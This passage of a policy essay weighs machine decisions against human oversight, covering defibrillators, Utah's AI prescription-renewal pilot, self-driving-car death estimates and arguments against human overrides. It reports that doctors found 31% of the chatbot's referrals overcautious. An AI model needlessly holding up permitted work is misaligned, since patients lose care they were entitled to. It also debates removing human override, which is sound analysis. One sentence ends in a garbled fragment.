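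### How a defibrillator decides to shock

Some people collapse because of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of beating. A shock can stop the quivering and allow a normal rhythm to return, but it can't restart a heart with no electrical activity. Telling these conditions apart requires reading the heart's electrical trace, which used to take a paramedic or a doctor.

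With an automated external defibrillator, a bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest and stands clear for a few seconds while the machine records the heart's electrical trace. The software measures the height, speed and regularity of the waves and looks for separate heartbeats. Chaotic waves above a minimum height indicate fibrillation. The software also classifies some very fast rhythms as needing a shock. The machine usually analyses several short stretches of the trace and charges only if most of them show a rhythm that needs a shock.

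A fully automatic model then gives a warning and delivers the shock. Other models wait for the bystander to press a button, which puts the bystander in the loop in the strict sense. But bystanders usually can't judge the heart rhythm. They can only check that the patient is unresponsive and that nobody is touching him.

The American Heart Association published accuracy targets for automated external defibrillators in 1997. The software should recommend a shock for more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation. It should wrongly recommend one for less than 1% of normal rhythms, and for less than 5% of flat traces and most other rhythms that a shock won't help. The targets allow a higher rate of missed shocks than of wrong ones. Errors can be more frequent in real emergencies, because chest compressions and movement distort the trace.

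### Waiting for an expert

According to the Association's guidelines, the chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation falls by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute before the shock if nobody gives chest compressions, and by 3 to 4 points if someone does. Terence Valenzuela and colleagues reported in 2000 on American casinos where security officers used defibrillators. Among patients whom someone saw collapse, 74% of those shocked within three minutes survived, compared with 49% of those shocked later. On average, the first shock came 4.4 minutes after the collapse, and paramedics arrived after 9.8 minutes.

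These times allow a rough comparison between letting the machine decide and waiting for an expert. Suppose 1,000 people with fibrillation all receive chest compressions, half survive if shocked after 4.4 minutes, and survival falls by 3.5 percentage points a minute after that, to about 31% when the paramedics arrive. If everyone waits for the paramedics, 310 survive. If the machine decides and misses 10% of cases, 450 of the 900 people it shocks survive, along with 31 of the 100 who have to wait. The total is 481 survivors, 171 more than if everyone waits.

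Missed cases can't reverse this result, because those patients are no worse off than they would be without the machine. Even if the machine missed half of the cases, it would still save about 95 people.

Wrong shocks could do harm. Suppose another 4,000 people collapse with rhythms that a shock won't help, and 5% of them would survive without one. If the machine wrongly shocks 5% of the 4,000, it shocks 200 people, about ten of whom would otherwise have lived. Even if every wrong shock were fatal, which is much too pessimistic, the machine would kill about ten people and save 171. Requiring an expert's approval would prevent those ten deaths but cause 171 others through delay, and these count in h.

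The Public Access Defibrillation trial, a randomised trial published in 2004, supports the direction of this arithmetic. Volunteers in some buildings and communities learned only resuscitation, while volunteers elsewhere also had defibrillators. There were 15 survivors among 107 cardiac arrests in the first group and 30 among 128 in the second. The researchers recorded no inappropriate shocks.

The case for letting a defibrillator decide alone would be weaker if a trained crew were already with the patient, because an expert could read the heart trace within seconds. The decision whether to shock is unusually narrow. Engineers can test the device before sale on thousands of recorded heart rhythms that specialists have agreed how to classify, whereas nobody has a comparable library of the situations a self-driving car might meet.

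### Utah's test of automatic prescription renewals

Waiting a few minutes for a repeat prescription makes little difference, so the case for removing the doctor must rest on cost and convenience. In January 2026 Utah began allowing Doctronic, a New York company, to renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

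| Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in all. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test.

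If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3/N rule. If none of all 1,250 did, it could still be as high as 0.24%. The later samples would be slow to reveal a rare error. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 renewals, doctors checking a tenth of them would find about one mistake per 100,000 renewals, usually after the patient had received the drug.

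The agreement also limits the software to renewing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, which don't include controlled substances or injectables. Patients have to prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

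### What the software can't see

The pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a new diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It argues that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with no more information. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or talk to a doctor, without requiring either.

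The original list was less cautious than the state implied. The memorandum relies partly on the claim that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes requiring current laboratory results for some listed drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

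### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah published from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

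Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two approved 97% of all renewals. The second review raises the figure because it gives those renewals another chance of approval. Out of every 1,000 renewals, the first doctor would have held up about 65, and about 22 would have remained unapproved after the second review.

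The agreement rate doesn't measure how often the doctors would catch the chatbot's errors. Nobody planted errors among the cases, so a doctor who approved everything without reading it would have had an agreement rate of 100%. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about an important symptom. The state has since begun an independent review.

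After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and the doctors as no worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to mislead the system might exploit.

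The company has made much stronger claims. According to Becker's, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company also cites its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. The study didn't test renewals, and matching doctors can't show the software is safer than they are.

Doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The results therefore don't show what happens when the software acts without a doctor's approval.

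### The objections of medical bodies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board's members had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Without that review, they said, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

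John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Politico that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash during a prescription renewal, and someone has to decide whether the drug caused it.

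The objection is strong for drugs like flecainide and weaker for an allergy tablet. It also depends on doctors actually reassessing patients at each renewal. The state's memorandum says that covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with limited individual review, though it notes that precise national data are lacking. If that is the usual practice, removing the doctor means losing less review than the board suggests.

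In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

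Leaving patients without their medicine can also kill them. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from trouble getting the prescription. That would imply about 37,500 deaths, but he includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals won't help them. The state says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

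Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state approved in October 2026. One lets Nolla Health's software choose a first prescription for acne from eight creams and gels. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

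## How a total of hundreds of thousands could arise

Investigators have traced a few hundred deaths in these cases to machines' decisions, most of them on the two Boeing flights. For the toll to reach hundreds of thousands, machines would have to do far more of the world's work than they do now. Driving is the best test of whether that toll is possible, because so many people die on the roads and governments count the deaths.

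### Road deaths if machines did all the driving

The most widely used count of road deaths comes from the World Health Organization, whose *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) gives 1.16 million for 2025. Suppose every vehicle drove itself and people travelled as much as they do now. If the vehicles were 10% safer than today's traffic, about 1.04 million people a year would still die, 116,000 fewer than now. If they were 50% safer, 580,000 would die, half as many as now. If they were 80% safer, 232,000 would die, 928,000 fewer than now.

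Other counts of road deaths change these results only slightly. WHO's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026) gives about 1.19 million deaths a year. Adhiambo's *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually* (2026) reports a study that found 1.34 million in 2023. The study's researchers had to estimate part of that total because some countries lack complete data, according to the Associated Press' *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026). If vehicles were 80% safer, about 238,000 deaths a year would remain under the first count and 268,000 under the second.

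Net deaths also depend on what would happen without the machines. iRAP's *WHO new data* shows that the number of road deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025 (the 21% in WHO's title is the fall in deaths per head). If the number keeps falling at that pace, about 1.01 million people a year will die on the roads in 20 years even without automation, so there will be fewer lives for the machines to save.

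An 80% reduction worldwide is also an optimistic assumption. Nearly a third of the dead are motorcyclists, and no company is close to selling a self-driving motorcycle. If automation prevented none of their deaths and 80% of the others, about 540,000 people a year would still die. That estimate is too high, since safer cars would hit fewer motorcyclists, but it shows how much the total depends on motorcycles. Most of the evidence on driverless cars also comes from American cities, and the United States had only about 36,600 road deaths in 2025, or 3% of the world's total.

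### Deaths in a crash and deaths from a decision

If every vehicle drives itself, nearly every road death will involve an automated vehicle, but the vehicle's decisions won't cause all of them. A pedestrian may step out too late for any car to stop, or a tyre may burst. Nobody knows what share of the deaths the vehicles' decisions would cause. The IIHS researchers' figure of 14% comes from roads that automated cars shared with human drivers.

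The table therefore uses three shares. Each figure is the number of deaths a year that the machines' own decisions would cause if all driving were automated, with a baseline of 1.16 million deaths.

| Safety of the vehicles | A tenth their fault | A third their fault | Half their fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | 104,000 | 348,000 | 522,000 |
| 50% safer | 58,000 | 193,000 | 290,000 |
| 80% safer | 23,000 | 77,000 | 116,000 |

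If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, three of the nine combinations reach it in a single year and all nine within a decade. Lee gave no period for his figure, and if all driving were automated, it would be hard to choose assumptions that make the figure wrong over ten years or more.

The share of travel that machines take over matters just as much. If they did a tenth of the world's driving, every number in the table would fall to about a tenth of its value. Vehicles that were 80% safer and at fault in a third of the deaths would kill about 7,700 people a year, so killing 200,000 would take them 26 years. If only high-income countries automated their driving, the number would be about 6,200 a year, because 92% of road deaths occur elsewhere. The straight-line version of RAND's early-release scenario gives 160,000 deaths in crashes of automated cars in the United States, but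 that total covers 50 years and counts deaths regardless of who was at fault.

A count of all crashes involving an automated vehicle would be especially misleading while people still drive some of the vehicles. If half of all vehicles drive themselves and any two are equally likely to collide, three quarters of two-vehicle crashes will involve at least one automated vehicle, even if automated vehicles cause almost none of them.

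Across all these assumptions, with machines doing between a tenth and all of the driving, the annual death toll ranges from about 2,300 to 522,000. The choice between WHO's count and the highest rival count changes it by only 16%. The same improvement in safety cuts the toll by a much larger share when the vehicles are already safe. Going from 80% to 90% safer halves the toll, while going from 10% to 20% safer cuts it by a ninth.

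### What supervisors would change

The middle figure in the bottom row is 77,000 deaths a year from the machines' decisions. If every vehicle also had a supervisor, harmful overrides could kill more people. The last two columns assume that these deaths equal 1% or 5% of today's road deaths, or about 12,000 and 58,000 a year. Both percentages are invented, because nobody has measured how many people harmful overrides kill.

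| Catch rate | Deaths from missed errors | Total with 12,000 override deaths | Total with 58,000 override deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77,000 | 89,000 | 135,000 |
| 30% | 54,000 | 66,000 | 112,000 |
| 60% | 31,000 | 43,000 | 89,000 |
| 90% | 8,000 | 19,000 | 66,000 |

If supervisors make few harmful overrides, supervision saves lives as long as they catch more than 15% of the machines' errors, but if they make many, they must catch more than 75%. Waymo's safety drivers in Arizona prevented or softened 62% of collisions, which would be enough only if harmful overrides were few. At the 99% that the FAA assumed for airline crews, missed errors would cause fewer than 800 deaths, but the deaths from harmful overrides would remain.

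The table may understate how many deaths supervisors would prevent. Most of the collisions that Waymo's safety drivers prevented began with somebody else's mistake, so supervisors might also prevent some of the 155,000 deaths that are not the machines' fault. Lee's claim doesn't concern those deaths, but a government deciding whether to require supervisors should count them.

### Why the catch rate changes as software improves

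A catch rate measured on early software can be badly wrong for the much better software that would drive a whole country's cars, even if the supervisors stay just as skilled and attentive.

Suppose weak software makes 1,000 errors that would each kill someone if no one intervened. In 700 of them, it fails to respond to something plainly visible, such as a parked fire engine, and supervisors catch 80%. In the other 300, a child runs out from behind a van or glare hides a cyclist, and supervisors catch 20%. They catch 620 errors in all, or 62%.

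Engineers then improve the software. They remove 95% of the easy errors, which supervisors kept reporting, but only 30% of the hard ones. That leaves 35 easy errors and 210 hard ones. The same supervisors now catch 28 of the easy errors and 42 of the hard ones, or 29% of the total. Deaths fall from 380 to 175, but someone who applied the old catch rate of 62% to the new software would have predicted 93, about half the true number.

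The share of errors that people catch could also rise. If engineers first fixed the errors that call for fast reactions, the remaining ones might be strange misreadings that any passenger would spot, which would fit Lee's argument about different kinds of mistake. The Uber car made this kind of error when it failed to recognise a woman walking with a bicycle. But a passenger would have to be watching, and people watch less closely as a machine becomes more reliable. There is no good reason to expect the old rate to hold without a new measurement.

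### One fault in a million cars

All the totals so far are averages. A fault shared by many machines can make the number of deaths in any one year much harder to predict, even if the average stays the same.

A hypothetical fleet of one million cars makes errors that kill an average of 100 people a year. If the errors are independent of each other, the toll will be between about 80 and 120 in 95 years out of 100. The same average could come from cars that make no fatal errors except when an update introduces a fault into all of them. If such an update has a 1% chance of happening each year and kills 10,000 people, the average is still 100 deaths a year (0.01 × 10,000), but 99 years out of 100 have no deaths.

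The two fleets kill the same number of people on average, but the second has a 90% chance of going ten years without killing anyone, so a regulator comparing their records would probably think it far safer. In a fleet of 100 million cars, a fault that killed people at the same rate per car would cause a million deaths, so deaths from one bad update could exceed Lee's figure.

Two precautions would limit the deaths from a single fault. If ten companies each ran a tenth of the million cars on separate software, each with the same 1% risk, a fault at one company would kill 1,000 people instead of 10,000. The average would stay at 100 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one such fault in a given year would rise to about 10%, but a disaster on the original scale would be almost impossible. The other precaution is to stop the fleet quickly. If a company grounded its million cars after the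 first 100 deaths, the average would fall from 100 a year to one. A recall could not do the same for independent errors, because they have no shared cause to remove.

Stopping the fleet works only if the deaths are spread over time. If a clock error disabled every car's braking software in the same minute, only the people in the cars would have time to react. They might save themselves if the fault was obvious, but even with a million people supervising, most would miss a fault of a kind that people tend to overlook.

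### Why medicine has no comparable total

The road estimate starts from a count of deaths that already reflects how much people drive and how dangerous driving is. Medicine has no equivalent count, so an estimate would need three numbers for the same machines: how many decisions they make without approval, how many of those are wrong, and how many patients die as a result. Hospitals and regulators don't record these numbers together.

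Each of the medical cases supplies only part of what is needed to estimate deaths from machine decisions. The surgical-robot reports count deaths but mostly concern surgeons' decisions, and the studies of diagnostic software measure errors but not deaths. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a million pumps make about 105 billion. Nobody has measured how often these decisions kill someone, but one death per billion decisions would mean about 105 deaths a year, and one per million would mean about 105,000.

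Totals for all medical error can't fill the gap. Researchers dispute them, partly because someone has to judge whether a patient who was already very ill would have survived without the error. Broader counts of harm are also hard to use. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) states that England's National Health Service receives reports of over two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death. That number combines deaths with injuries that patients survive, and includes mistakes such as operating on the wrong part of the body.

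Even an undisputed total would mostly count deaths from human mistakes. It could be a baseline for net deaths, showing how many lives better machines might save. But subtracting 80% from it, as in the road estimate, would assume that machines do all the work of medicine and that someone has measured how much safer they are.

### Deaths from industrial robots

Lee's article also mentions industrial robots, which have been used around people for much longer than driverless cars have. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. At that rate, it would take more than 120,000 years for 200,000 deaths to occur in American workplaces.

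Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He thinks the search probably missed some deaths, because the descriptions were often short and the census had no code for robots. According to Winfield and colleagues, the institute had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992–2015, a shorter period than Layne's. His manual check may explain part of the difference between the two figures. Even several times as many deaths would be very few compared with road deaths.

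Deaths hardly changed over the period, with seven to nine in each five- or six-year span. Meanwhile, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, although the comparison is weak because the installations are worldwide and the deaths are American.

Few of these deaths are clear decision errors. In 32 of the 41, the robot struck or crushed someone while moving under its own power, but most of the robots were traditional fixed machines that repeat programmed movements. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. In one case that Layne describes, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. The usual protection, a cage around the robot and a rule that workers cut the power before they go in, keeps people away from the machine instead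 of relying on them to correct it in time.

Robots outside factories may be more dangerous. Winfield and colleagues expect accidents to be more common with robots that help elderly people at home, because the users have no training and no cage separates them from the robot. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes a robotic anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, possibly because of a software failure. It fired dozens of rounds in less than a second, too fast for any supervisor to stop it. The accident killed as many people as American workplace robots did in any five-year span in Layne's count.

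### Woods's case for barring people from overriding machines

If harmful overrides can kill more people than supervisors save, it may be better to have no supervisor. Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues this for some kinds of decision in *Robophobia* (2022). He thinks the fair way to judge a machine is by whether it does better than the alternative. People often reject a machine after seeing it fail once, he says, even when the person who would replace it fails more often. If they can override the machine, they will do so in the wrong cases, and its advantage may disappear.

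Woods cites research by Megan Stevenson on American judges who received computer predictions to help them decide which defendants to release before trial. Most ignored or overruled the predictions. He blames the combination of automation and human control for the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. He suggests that for some tasks a machine alone is safest, a person alone is less safe, and the two together are the most dangerous. For those tasks, lawmakers could allow only fully human or fully automated decisions.

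The evidence for the first half of Woods's ranking is fairly good where the machine is much better than people, as Waymo's cars seem to be on city streets. The evidence for the second half is weaker. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did better on average than people alone. Woods's own account of aviation is also evidence against the second half. He says computers have made flying safer than ever, and that this gain far outweighs the accidents caused by complacent pilots. Airliners achieved that record with pilots on board who could take over.

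Woods would also accept a machine that is worse than people at first, if there were good reason to expect rapid improvement. His example is a car 20% worse than human drivers. If such cars did all the world's driving, they would add 232,000 deaths a year. Once they became 80% safer than today's traffic, they would save that many lives every three months, so even a few years of extra deaths could be worth accepting. As with RAND's early release, this reasoning fails if the expected improvement never comes.

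### Accountability and unusual situations

One objection is that someone must be held responsible for a fatal decision. Woods concedes that a machine can improve people's lives and still give its owner too much power with too little accountability. Schneier and Ottenheimer want laws establishing who is responsible when a robot causes harm. In a World Economic Forum article, Lee asks whether the manufacturer or the engineer who wrote the algorithm should also be liable after a crash like Uber's.

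Keeping a person in the car is a poor way to ensure accountability. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which operators take the blame for accidents they could not fully control. Lawmakers could hold the company liable whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat, so the need for accountability is a better reason to change the law than to keep the power to override.

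Unusual situations are a more serious problem for Woods, because a machine can be safer than people on average and still fail in circumstances its designers never considered. On the Lion Air flight the day before the first 737 MAX crash, everyone on board survived because the crew overrode the software. If a rule had forbidden overrides, the flight would probably have crashed. Woods allows for a higher standard where people lack information about a machine's performance, and they have the least information about how it performs in rare emergencies.

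Lawmakers could let people stop a machine without letting them steer it. A passenger in a driverless taxi who sees floodwater ahead needs only a stop button, and a surgeon can usually finish an operation after switching off the robot. Stopping isn't always safe, since a taxi that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so pilots who disconnect faulty software must be able to fly the aircraft themselves.
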